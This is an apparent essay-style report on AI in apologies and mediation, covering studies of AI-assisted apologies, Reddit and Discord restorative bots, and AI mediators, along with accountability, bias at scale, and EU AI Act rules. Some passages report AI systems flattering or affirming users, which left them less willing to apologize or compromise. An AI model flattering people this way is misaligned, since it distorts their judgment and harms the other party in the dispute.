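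The reasoning is that an apology matters because it shows Ana that Ben regrets what he did. It can show this only if he would have been unlikely to send it without regret. Finding the words himself would take effort and some embarrassment, which people seldom put themselves through for something they don't regret. With a chatbot, Ben can send the same message after ten seconds' work whether or not he regrets what he did, so Ana can't tell if he does.

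One objection is that people have always had help with hard letters. They ask a friend, a priest or a lawyer, or buy a card with a printed message, and nobody thinks this makes every such apology worthless. But getting help from a person can be harder than getting it from a chatbot. If Ben asks his sister, he has to admit to her what he did, and she may tell him that his account is too easy on him. That is a reason to value the admission, but it doesn't matter much who chose the wording of the apology.

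Ben can also sincerely adopt words he didn't write. Many couples marry with vows somebody else wrote, and they mean them. Ben might read the chatbot's draft, delete "any inconvenience", and find that the rest is what he had been trying to say for a week. It then seems fair to call the apology his, provided he understands it, believes it and is ready to answer Ana's questions about it.

Effort is an unreliable sign of regret. A fluent person can write a moving apology in two minutes without meaning it, while someone with shaky English may spend an hour on three flat sentences. A rule against help with writing apologies would therefore favor fluent people.

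An apology can also admit what happened and make a promise, as well as reveal a feeling. If Ben writes that he played until two in the morning after promising to stop, Ana no longer has to argue about whether it happened. If he adds that he will wear a headset, she has a promise to hold him to. The admission and the promise are useful to her whoever drafted them.

An apology can therefore have value even if it took no effort. But such an apology is poor evidence of regret, so Ana has reason to look for other evidence. Ben could provide it by keeping the noise down for a month or by apologizing in person. The victims in the London robbery trial heard their apologies in person, which may be partly why so many believed them. But the victims could also ask questions and hear explanations, so the trial can't separate the effect of meeting face to face from the effect of a long conversation.

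### How people judge an apology that AI helped write

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested how knowing about AI help changes people's view of the sender. Participants imagined that they and a friend, John, had worked on a neighborhood event that others then harshly criticized. They read a message from John, and for half of them it ended with a note that AI had helped write parts of it. GPT-4 had generated the messages in both versions, so only the note differed.

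In the first experiment, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate as John had. The researchers divided the warm rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means that the two ratings were equal, so the message is no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it.

In the second experiment, 280 people directly rated how warm John seemed on a seven-point scale. He scored 5.83 when he apologized without the label and 4.75 with it. When he blamed the participant for the failure, he scored 4.08 without the label and 4.22 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the label didn't simply make people dislike him. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence about the sender, whether the message is kind or unkind.

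Participants were also fairly charitable about why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, 11 that he was lazy and only 9 that he didn't care about the recipient. This supports the weaker claim about effort, but not the idea that an assisted apology is worthless. The experiments had only about 30 to 35 people for each version of a message, and John was imaginary and had done the participants little harm. The experiments measured how warm he seemed, not whether anyone forgave him. Ana, after months of lost sleep, might be much harsher, or might only care that the noise stops.

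If Ana knows that Ben has a chatbot on his phone, she might doubt even an unlabeled apology that he wrote alone. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a messaging tool for couples, describes an idea from Wolfe and colleagues called "Empathy Fog". When AI writes or heavily mediates messages, the recipient can't tell how much empathy, attention and effort came from the sender. So far this is more a plausible worry than a measured effect on apologies.

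If Ben mentions the AI's help, his apology will probably count for less, but if he hides it and Ana finds out, she may trust him less than before. An AI system could spare him most of this problem by asking him what he did, what it was like for her, and what he will do differently, instead of writing the apology for him. He could then write his own answer and ask the system to correct the grammar. Users seem to want this kind of help. Chan and colleagues cite research in which people strongly opposed having AI reply for them and preferred it to act like a coach or a "wise friend".

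### Restorative tools on Discord and Reddit

Online communities have begun to try restorative tools, mostly because moderators usually just delete comments or ban people. Doan and Seering's *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (2025) describes ApoloBot, which they built for Discord, a platform for chat communities. When a moderator mutes someone for hurting another member, the bot privately asks the victim whether they want an apology. If they do, it invites the offender to write one for a chance to have the mute lifted. The moderator reviews the apology, and the victim decides whether to accept it. The bot only passes along what the members write.

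Of the 16 moderators who discussed the tool, six installed it for four weeks, but only two used it because the other four had no suitable cases. One of the two said that people who apologized through the bot went back to normal with each other, whereas people tended to hold grudges after an ordinary mute. This is encouraging, but it is one moderator's impression, and Doan and Seering did not interview any victims or offenders.

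The design has two weaknesses. The offender gains something by apologizing, which gives the victim a reason to doubt him. The bot also approaches the victim before anyone knows whether the offender accepts responsibility. One moderator worried about victims who write a heartfelt request and never get a reply, and the dissatisfaction of some victims in the conference trials suggests that her worry was justified. Preparing the offender first would avoid this. An AI system could find out privately whether Ben was willing to say anything before it asked Ana what she needed to hear.

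*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on Reddit, in which AI talked to offenders alone. The researchers invited people to chat with a bot about their behavior after moderators had removed their comments for insults, threats and similar abuse. About 12% (893 people) agreed, without payment. The researchers assigned them to a control group with no chat or to one of five chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

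The first three bots asked about the removed comment, and many people found them condescending. Self-reflection appeared in 12% of these conversations and hostility in 29%. Two later bots began with broader questions, such as whether the person had ever done something online that they weren't proud of. Self-reflection rose to 34% and hostility fell to 11%. The invitation had also changed, and fewer people accepted it (9%, down from 20%), so the later bots may have talked to a more willing group.

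Some participants expressed remorse or promised to do better. One, who had insulted another user, defended the comment at first but then conceded, "I think I was just disturbed by the whole thing." But compared with the control group, none of the bots significantly changed how toxic people's comments were over the four weeks after moderators removed the original comments. The bots may also have worked best on the people who least needed them, since people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation.

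The models are old and the chats were short, with a median of three messages from each side, so a better system might do more. But the result is a good reason not to treat a contrite conversation with a chatbot as evidence that someone will behave differently. The people who had been insulted also took no part in the chats, so they got no apology and had no say in what should happen next.

### Where a human witness may be necessary

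AI could take over some of the preparation for a restorative meeting, such as explaining the process to Ana and Ben separately and helping each of them work out what to say. The Reddit experiment shows that some people will reflect on their conduct with a chatbot, but not that this leads to a better meeting. If the chatbot flattered Ben, the preparation would do harm, because people became less willing to apologize after an AI told them they were right.

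Translation is another good candidate, because the UN and Council of Europe texts call for it where people need it. The system should show Ben's original words beside the translation, so a bilingual friend can check whether "I'm ashamed" has become "I regret the situation".

Reminders are even simpler. A week after Ben promises to wear a headset, the system could ask both of them how it is going, but it shouldn't check by listening through his microphone. If he has broken the promise, it could suggest another conversation, much as a broken agreement goes back to the program under the Basic Principles.

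The argument for human witnesses comes from theories about why conferences work. The criminologist John Braithwaite argues in his theory of reintegrative shaming that a community should condemn what someone did while still valuing and accepting him as a person. The sociologist Randall Collins emphasizes the intense emotion people stir in one another when they gather. On either account, Ben changes partly because people whose opinion matters to him are in the room.

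Nobody has established this, and Strang and colleagues point out that no study has tested the competing theories against each other. None of the conference trials replaced a human facilitator with an AI system, so they don't show what would be lost. It isn't clear that the witness has to be the victim, because Make-it-Right let some young people meet a surrogate. Two trials without a personal victim, one on drunk driving and the other on shoplifting from companies, reached opposite results.

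We don't need an experiment to know that some parts of repair require particular people. Only Ana can forgive Ben for the noise. If she has told their friends that he doesn't keep his word, only those friends can decide to trust him again. An AI system can help Ben prepare to apologize to Ana and suggest that he bring someone they both trust, but it can't accept his apology on anyone's behalf.

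## Competence, accountability and the effect of scale

If a human facilitator pushed Ben into a humiliating apology, he could complain to the program that trained and supervised her. He may have nobody to complain to if a chatbot does it. The same chatbot may also be giving similar advice in thousands of other disputes at the same time.

### What the professions require of a practitioner

The 2005 Model Standards allow a mediator to take a case only if she is competent to meet the parties' reasonable expectations. They don't require a license, and the parties may choose anyone whose qualifications satisfy them. She should keep up her training and let the parties know about her experience and approach. Her advertising must be truthful and may not promise a result. If she finds during a mediation that the case is beyond her competence, she must tell the parties as soon as she can and then get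 help, withdraw or take another suitable step.

No complaints body enforces the Model Standards, though some American courts certify mediators and can remove them from their lists. Supervision is closer for family mediators in England and Wales, where those registered with the Family Mediation Council work with an experienced consultant who advises them on their cases. An unhappy client complains first to the mediator and can then go to the council's regulator, the Family Mediation Standards Board.

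People rely on a human mediator's training and reputation partly because they cannot watch her handle a thousand disputes before hiring her. A developer can test an AI intermediary on that many disputes before anyone uses it, so published results on quarrels like Ana and Ben's would be a better qualification than any certificate.

### Who carries the duties when the third party is software

Software can't pay damages or answer to a professional body, so people or companies have to carry these duties for it. The developer trains the model, and a service may offer it for disputes and employ someone to supervise it. The table shows one sensible way to divide the duties, and what remains of them when Ana and Ben use a general chatbot instead.

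| Duty | Human mediator | Service that runs an AI mediator | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The mediator | The developer tests the model, and the service tests it on its own kind of dispute | The developer, for general ability |
| Honesty about qualifications | The mediator | The service | The developer |
| Supervision | An experienced colleague | A named employee | Nobody |
| Complaints | The mediator, then any professional body | The service, then any outside body it has joined | The developer alone |
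| Withdrawal | The mediator | The service, which needs people to take over | The model can suggest other help, but nobody takes over |

The service can't leave testing to the developer, who may not know that anyone is using the model for deposit disputes. It also has to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) asks mediators to check that a tool is still suitable after an update or a change in its terms.

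Some organizations have accepted duties of this kind. In its principles for governing AI, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) commits to "human ownership" of AI across its processes and to continuous assessment of its suppliers. Because the association set these commitments for itself, their value depends on whether outsiders can check that it keeps them.

Human supervision quickly becomes expensive as caseloads grow. The association also has an AI Arbitrator, which drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review and finalize, according to the NCTDR's *Cyberweek 2026* (2026). In *The AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator* (2025), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer questions how arbitrators can check such drafts effectively and still save time. If a service handled a million personal disputes a year, spending ten minutes reviewing each would take about 167,000 hours, the work of roughly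 100 full-time reviewers.

One person could read a random sample of 1,000 disputes in about a month. A fault that occurs in 1% of disputes would almost certainly appear in it. A fault that occurs in one dispute in 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing, although it would affect 100 disputes a year. Reviewers should therefore also look at the cases most likely to contain serious mistakes, such as those where someone left suddenly or mentioned being afraid.

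Withdrawing from disputes also requires staff. If the same service passed 3% of its disputes to human mediators for two hours each, it would need 60,000 hours of their time, or nearly 40 full-time mediators. A company that hasn't hired them has a reason to design a system that rarely refers anyone.

Accountability is weakest in the handling of complaints. The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR), based at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) jointly publish standards for resolving disputes online. A company can certify itself by declaring that it meets the standards and will answer questions about how it does so. The center may then list the company, but neither body endorses it, so a dissatisfied user's complaint goes back to the company. In slides posted by Santa Clara Law (2026), Colin Rule,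 who runs the dispute resolution company ODR.com, warned that "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court" and included complaints, certification and continued monitoring among the ethical issues for platform designers.

Ben's position is worse if only Ana used the chatbot. He has no contract with the developer, and probably no copy of the conversation to base a complaint on.

Even a good complaints procedure will miss small errors. Ben would notice if an AI mediator insulted him, but not if it suggested he get £430 back when a fair figure was £450.

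### Shared error and independent error

Suppose every mediator has a slight lean in deposit disputes. On average, one mediator's settlements leave the person holding the deposit £15 better off than a fair settlement would, and another's leave them £25 worse off. Across all mediators, the leans average zero with a standard deviation of £20, so about two-thirds of mediators lean by less than £20 in either direction.

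If 10,000 such mediators handle equal numbers of disputes and their leans are independent, the leans mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of their average lean is £20/√10,000, or 20p. If everyone instead uses one AI system whose lean comes from the same spread, nothing cancels it and the standard deviation stays at £20. Over a million disputes, a lean of one standard deviation would move a net £200,000 from one side to the other with the human mediators, and £20 million with the single system.

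Ben has only one dispute, so his risk is the same whether he gets a random mediator or the AI system. If the leans follow a normal distribution, he can expect a lean of about £16 on average. Across society, however, many mediators would cause some people who hold deposits to lose and others to gain, while a single system would cause them all to lose or all to gain.

The difference between using many mediators and using one AI system matters most for repeat users. If the lean in each dispute has a standard deviation of £20, a letting agent who took 50 disputes to 50 different mediators would face a total lean with a standard deviation of £141 (£20 × √50). With one AI system it would be £1,000 (£20 × 50), because the same lean would apply to every dispute. If that lean favored landlords, the agent would gain year after year from tenants who had each lost too little to investigate.

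This calculation flatters human mediators, though, because their leans are not really independent. They take similar courses, read the same standards and often come from similar backgrounds. If a fraction ρ of the variance in their leans comes from something they all share, the standard deviation of the average lean for n mediators is:

£20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at only 0.1, the average lean of 10,000 mediators is typically £6.33, so the single system's typical lean is about three times as large, not 100 times. Adding more mediators would hardly reduce their average lean, because the part they share does not cancel out.

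Competition between AI companies offers limited protection. By the same formula, if five systems had independent leans and equal shares of the disputes, their average lean would have a standard deviation of about £9. If half of the variance were shared, it would be about £15.50. Developers train on much of the same text, and the four models that judged Reddit conflicts all leaned towards women, so a good deal of the variance is probably shared.

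### Auditing and correcting one system

A single AI system is much easier to examine than 10,000 human mediators. Suppose the difference between the system's suggestion and the fair figure varies across deposit disputes with a standard deviation of £100. A tester who compared the two in 400 disputes would measure the system's average bias with a standard error of £5 (£100/√400), so a bias of £20 would be easy to detect. A human mediator who handled 25 such disputes a year would need 16 years to produce as much evidence, and might have changed her approach by then.

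The developer could then correct the bias for every user at once. No professional body could retrain 10,000 mediators that quickly, and many of them wouldn't believe they were biased.

This advantage depends on somebody doing the audit and having fair figures to compare the results with. If the experts who set those figures share the system's bias, the audit won't reveal it. A faulty update also reaches everyone at once, so a company should try each change on a small share of disputes first and keep the previous version ready to restore. A single system that outsiders test regularly may well be fairer than thousands of mediators whom nobody tests. But if only its owner can test it, the system is more dangerous than those mediators, because its errors don't cancel out and nobody else can find them.

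### People who would never hire a mediator

The best argument for accepting some shared error is that most people in Ana and Ben's position would never have a human mediator. A mediator charging £120 an hour for three hours would cost £360, more than twice the £150 that Ana kept for the worktop. A report from the International Chamber of Commerce and the Asian Development Bank, which the NCTDR quotes, calls commercial disputes "low-value" when the expected cost of resolving them is more than the claim is worth. The report is about small businesses, but many household disputes fit that description.

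The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The figure shows that professional help often fails to reach people with little money, but it does not measure how many of them want a mediator. Many quarrels between flatmates or relatives never become legal problems, and some people would rather deal with them alone.

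For these people, the fair comparison is between an AI intermediary and no help. An AI system that leans £20 toward one side could still leave both Ana and Ben better off than a lawsuit or a year of resentment would. The argument is weaker where a court or charity already provides a free mediator, since the AI system might replace her instead of reaching anyone new. It also doesn't justify poor screening for abuse, because a frightened person may be better off with no mediation than with bad mediation.

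### Whether one idea of fairness could displace local ones

An AI system that many people use can also spread one idea of a reasonable settlement. Ben's friends may expect people to repair what they damage themselves, while Ana's may expect flatmates to split the cost of any damage nobody can explain. A mediator from the same town might know both customs, or at least ask about them. If the system recommends a 50–50 split to everyone, people may come to expect that split before they have talked to each other.

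This could happen without anyone being persuaded that splitting is fairer. Ben might accept a split because he assumes that Ana's chatbot will tell her the same thing and that she won't settle for less. People would then post their settlements online. If developers collected those posts as training data, the next model would be trained on more evidence that splitting is normal. Eventually it would be hard to tell whether the system's advice reflected an existing custom or had created it.

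No study has followed this process in personal disputes, so it remains a prediction. It is somewhat plausible because a figure can shape a negotiation even when people know little about its source. Slaw's *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, warns mediators that a settlement range produced by AI may look objective even though it is only as good as its assumptions. The range may also leave out things that matter to the parties but have no price, such as an acknowledgment.

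Losing a local norm isn't always bad. If the local custom is that whoever holds the deposit keeps it, Ben would be glad to have an adviser who didn't know about it. Laws on deposits also displace local customs, but a legislature passes them openly and voters can object, whereas a company can change what its system treats as reasonable without telling anyone.

A developer could reduce the problem by having the system ask Ana and Ben what people they know would do, before it mentions any figure. It could also publish how its suggestions vary by region and type of dispute, so that outsiders could see whether worktop disputes across the country were all ending in the same split.

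### Professional guidance on AI

Professional bodies have recently issued a good deal of guidance on AI, but most of it assumes that a human mediator is in charge. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025), prepared by its Mediation Committee, cover the use of AI by mediators, parties, their representatives and mediation institutions. They set out benefits and risks and provide a sample statement for disclosing AI use. They exclude software that follows fixed rules, so they would not cover a calculator that always proposed the midpoint.

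The Family Mediation Standards Board's guidance of February 2026, published by the Family Mediation Council, consists of nine short principles. The board declined to assess individual products because there are too many and they change too fast. It says mediators should instead check where a tool stores data, what it can access and whether using it might make them look partial. It also says they should not let AI erode their skills.

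In April 2026, UMass Amherst (2026) announced joint guidance from NCTDR and ICODR for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators who use AI. It builds on the two bodies' standards for online dispute resolution, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted in *Transaction assurance in E-commerce* (2025). The ISO version covers only disputes over online purchases, and it uses "should" in many places where the original has "must".

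| Guidance | Disclosure | Consent | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, June 2025 | Sample statement about AI use | Party autonomy is one of the safeguards | The sample statement confirms that AI output is not the final authority |
| Family Mediation Council, February 2026 | Privacy notices where data law calls for them | Clients must consent to the tools and to any storage of their data | "Critical"; mediators check outputs themselves |
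| NCTDR and ICODR, April 2026 | Practitioners clearly disclose when they use AI | UMass Amherst mentions no separate rule | Consistent oversight; practitioners remain responsible |
| ISO, March 2025 | Providers disclose how far technology shapes options and outcomes | No separate rule in the basic principles | People oversee outcomes and how much control AI has |

Guidelines on mediators' use of AI differ most on consent. The Virginia Judicial System is stricter than most, advising mediators to get every party's informed consent to the technology and to let anyone who is uncomfortable opt out of the mediation. It also warns mediators not to ignore the possibility that a party is secretly using AI. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) includes a disclosure statement that mediators can adapt, and recommends treating AI output as something to explore,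 not as a conclusion.

This guidance helps Ana and Ben if they hire a mediator who uses AI. Without one, nobody is there to carry out instructions such as "check the output." Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, by a member of a Brazilian committee that is drafting its own guidelines, notes that in court the "human in the loop" is the judge, but in mediation it is the mediator, who also runs the conversation. Removing the mediator therefore also removes the person supervising the AI.

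The advice can conflict with the purpose of an AI intermediary. The Slaw column rates settlement proposals among the riskiest uses of AI. It would let a mediator use AI-generated proposals only in private preparation, never presenting them to the parties as neutral or fair. An AI system that proposes terms directly to Ana and Ben does what the columnist tells mediators to avoid.

The main exceptions are the ISO text and the standards behind it, which apply to companies and platforms. They call for platforms that outsiders can audit, with the results available to users. Providers should disclose conflicts of interest and have expertise in dispute resolution and in the language and culture of the people they serve. The ICODR version applies to any technology used to handle disputes, so it could cover a mediation app for flatmates. But it is voluntary, and a company that offers a general chatbot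 could say it isn't in the business of resolving disputes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, bans some AI systems and imposes its heaviest duties on those it permits but classes as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must manage and test for risks, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the rules before they sell it. These duties would fill several of the gaps that a general chatbot leaves.

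The Act lists as high-risk AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also lists systems intended "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", meaning the settlement of disputes outside court. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) limits this to procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the EU AI Act's high-risk categories in May 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the guidelines count mediation as alternative dispute resolution, although they define that term as "adjudicating" a dispute, which mediators don't do. But AI used in mediation would typically not be high-risk, because the outcome of a mediation does not by itself bind anyone. AI used in arbitration usually would be,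 even if it only helps a human arbitrator decide, because courts can enforce the decision.

If Ana and Ben lived in Lyon, their private chat with an AI system would therefore probably not be high-risk. They might sign a binding contract at the end, but only if they both chose to. That could change if they promised beforehand to accept whatever figure the system gave. The process would then be closer to arbitration, and whether it was high-risk would depend partly on national law.

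The rule is even less likely to cover Ana's solo use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tools intended for the parties or their lawyers, because neither acts on behalf of a judicial authority. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes from the duties of a "deployer", or professional user. In the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the examples for courts and alternative dispute resolution all involve court work, and none involves a mediation chatbot.

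A developer can't rely entirely on calling its product general-purpose, though. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft effectively presumes that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them throughout its documentation. A sentence in the terms of service might not be enough. The presumption could matter to a company that advertised its chatbot for deciding disputes, but it wouldn't turn ordinary mediation into a high-risk use. An employer's system could also be high-risk under the Act's separate employment heading, for example if it used what employees told it about their quarrels to decide whom to promote.

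The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list, including those for dispute resolution. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers has until 2 August 2028. The guidelines are not law, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), so their treatment of mediation could still change.

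Chatbot providers have a lighter duty, whether or not their chatbots are high-risk, to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Before the amendment passed, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that this duty would keep its original date of 2 August 2026. The duty would require a mediation chatbot to tell Ana and Ben that it is an AI, but would not require the provider to test it on quarrels or give either of them somewhere to complain.

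## What experiments with AI mediators have found

Most evidence on how well AI mediators work comes from university experiments, which are generally small and recent. How good the results look depends on what mediation is supposed to achieve.

### What counts as success

Mediation services often report how many disputes end in agreement, because agreements are easy to count. But the settlement rate is a poor measure by itself. The parents in *Allen v. Leal*, for example, signed a settlement after a day of pressure and phoned their lawyer that night to get out of it. An impasse can also be the right result, for instance if Ben has a dated photograph of the worktop and a court would probably give him all £900.

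Joint gain is what an agreement is worth to both people together. Suppose Ana keeps £150 of the deposit and Ben pays £30 to have his old desk taken away, though Ana would have paid £60 for it. If she keeps £120 and the desk instead, she is better off by £30 and Ben by £60. A mediator who settled the dispute without learning that Ana wanted the desk would have missed this £90 of joint gain.

People also care about how they reached a deal. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) drew its measures from the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire by Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu. The questionnaire covers the terms of the deal, how competent people felt, whether the process seemed fair, and how much they trust the other side.

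None of this shows whether the agreement lasts or what happens to the relationship. Under their original deal, Ana still owes Ben £150 for a month after he leaves, and he will think much less of the mediation if she never pays it. Flatmates who are parting may only need the money to be paid, but separated parents have to deal with each other for years.

### What human mediators achieve

In a study for the Maryland judiciary, Lorig Charkoudian and colleagues observed what mediators did in real small-claims cases and questioned the parties, some of them again months later. When mediators asked the parties for their own ideas, the parties were more likely to agree and less likely to return to court in the next year to enforce the agreement. The more time parties spent in private sessions, the more they tended to feel that the mediator had pressured them. The study did not assign these methods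 at random, and mediators may separate people who are already getting on badly. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about AI designs in which the parties never talk to each other.

Robert Emery and colleagues randomly assigned separated parents who were heading for a custody hearing to mediation or the ordinary court process, then followed them for twelve years. Mediation took only about five hours on average. Twelve years later, parents who lived apart from their children had more contact with them if they had mediated. The study had only a few dozen families in each group, but it is rare evidence that a short mediation can have lasting effects. By contrast, in the Washington trial of parents who had reported partner violence, most of the early advantages of mediation had disappeared after a year. Results from the end of a session are evidently a poor guide to what happens later.

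### A live dispute with an AI mediator

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) is the closest test of an AI system mediating a heated dispute in real time. The researchers asked 164 Americans to play an online seller arguing with a buyer over a basketball jersey. The buyer bought it for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The buyer and seller had to settle the refund, the reviews and who, if anyone, would apologize.

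Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each one mattered. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they had said they wanted, but they got no bonus if either side walked away. The two sides then argued by text, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator present.

The AI mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. After every message, GPT-5 mini rated from one to ten how much the dispute needed an intervention, and if the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote one. The human mediators were 50 people from the same recruitment website, without professional training. Both kinds of mediator had nearly the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if it stalled, became hostile, rested on a misunderstanding or involved an impossible demand, or if someone asked for help.

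| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Share of opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | None |

The differences in impasse rates could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The AI's rate was 10.7 percentage points lower than the human mediators', but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points higher to 30 points lower. The experiment therefore can't establish whether AI mediation leads to fewer impasses than human mediation or more. It would have needed roughly 390 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 54% to 44%.

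The results for emotion were clearer. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how much anger, fear and sadness each of the seller's messages expressed, on a scale where the scores for all emotions add up to one. The average score fell from 0.24 just before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 just after it. Human mediators' messages made no significant difference.

People often calm down a little after an outburst anyway, so a drop after an intervention proves little by itself. To check for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in, and found no significant drop there. Compassion and joy also rose after the AI's messages, from 0.09 to 0.14, but this change did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .11).

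The AI was also much more specific than the human volunteers. One of its messages proposed two complete settlements. In one, the buyer would return the item for a full refund and pay for shipping, and both sides would post neutral updates. A typical human message told the parties that they would both have to compromise.

### Integrative potential

A trade-off can help only if the two people care about different things. Hale and Gratch call the room for such trades integrative potential, and calculate it from the points that each side gave to the issues:

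Integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of points

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match in their proportions. The calculation multiplies the two people's points on each issue, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The integrative potential is 0 when both people divide their points in the same proportions (a similarity of 1) and 1 when they care about entirely different issues (a similarity of 0).

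The buyer's priorities were the same in every dispute. The table compares them with the average seller's.

| Issue | Buyer's points | Average seller's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 2,217.3 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 424.2 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 251.2 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 | 196.3 |

The products add up to 3,089. The buyer's list has a length of √3,870, or about 62.2, and the seller's has a length of √2,905.8, or about 53.9. The similarity is 3,089 ÷ (62.2 × 53.9), which is about 0.92, so the integrative potential is about 0.08.

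That is very low, because the buyer and the average seller both care most about the money. But individual sellers varied a lot. A seller who gave 70 points to getting the bad review removed and 10 to each of the other issues would have an integrative potential of 0.59. That seller could grant a refund in return for the review's removal and do very well.

Both sides can still gain when the score is only 0.08. If both reviews stay up, the buyer gets 14 points from the reviews and the average seller gets 15.7. If both come down, the buyer gets 16 and the seller 30.3. Both can also receive an apology, although the formula treats a shared wish for one as leaving less room for a deal. The measure usefully summarizes how much people's priorities differ, but it can understate the gains a good mediator could find.

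When integrative potential was high, the two sides earned more points in total with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The difference was significant for the seller's points (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16). About half of all disputes ended in an impasse, which counted as zero points for both sides, so some of the apparent gain could come from more agreements rather than better ones.

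### How far the jersey experiment reaches

GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, so no human argued with another. The researchers chose this because many human buyers don't get angry, and they wanted disputes that needed a mediator. Without a mediator, 54% of the disputes ended in impasse, compared with about one in five in the earlier research that supplied the scenario, where people played both roles. The AI buyer was probably more stubborn than most people, and it may also have reacted differently to an AI mediator's proposals than a person would.

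The comparison with humans was also easy for the AI because the human mediators were volunteers rather than professionals. The volunteers told people to compromise, while a professional might have asked why the review hurt so much. Hale and Gratch say that such a system should be compared with trained mediators before anyone uses it in serious disputes.

Both the AI and human mediators could see both sides' points, which showed each person's private priorities. Mediators aren't given this information in an ordinary mediation. The experiment therefore tested whether an AI system can use people's priorities, but not whether it can discover them or keep them secret. The human mediators' bonus also depended on the parties reaching a good deal, an incentive that mediators should avoid under professional standards.

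When 255 people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings agreed moderately with the model's emotion scores for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Anger and fear contributed most to the drop in negative emotion, but the fear scores seem to mean very little. The finding is therefore best read as some evidence that the AI's messages made sellers sound less angry.

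Hale and Gratch note that an AI system that suggests so many trades is closer to an evaluative mediator than a facilitative one. The Maryland research found lasting benefits when mediators asked the parties for their own solutions. An AI system could ask first and suggest later, but this experiment did not measure whether the sellers felt the deal was their own or whether they would have kept to it.

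### Preparing for a conversation with flatmates

Bergen and Kraus tested an AI system at an earlier stage, when a mediator meets each person alone. Mediators often skip this preparation. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantial conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases.

Their system used four copies of GPT-4o: one talked to the user, one estimated what the user cared about, one checked each message before the user saw it, and one wrote a report for a human mediator. In the first experiment, 38 students imagined being in a dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes each.

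Trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI, and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Confidence in a good result for everyone also rose in both groups. Only the students with a human mediator became significantly more confident about negotiating, and only those with the AI felt better prepared to stick to their principles. Helping people understand the other side is a large part of the purpose of preparation, but neither kind made students feel readier to do so.

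The AI estimated students' preferences more accurately than the professional mediators did. Its root mean square error, a measure that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. The comparison may favor the AI a little, because one copy of the model only made estimates, while a human mediator had to make them and hold the conversation at the same time. But working out what people want is central to a mediator's job, and this is good evidence that an AI system can do it in a simple case.

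The AI was worse at leaving people open to compromise. It affirmed what the student had said in some way in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the humans. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, by 0.20 points on average, but less important after talking to a professional, by 0.36 points. If Ana prepared with this system, she might arrive more certain that quiet after eleven was non-negotiable.

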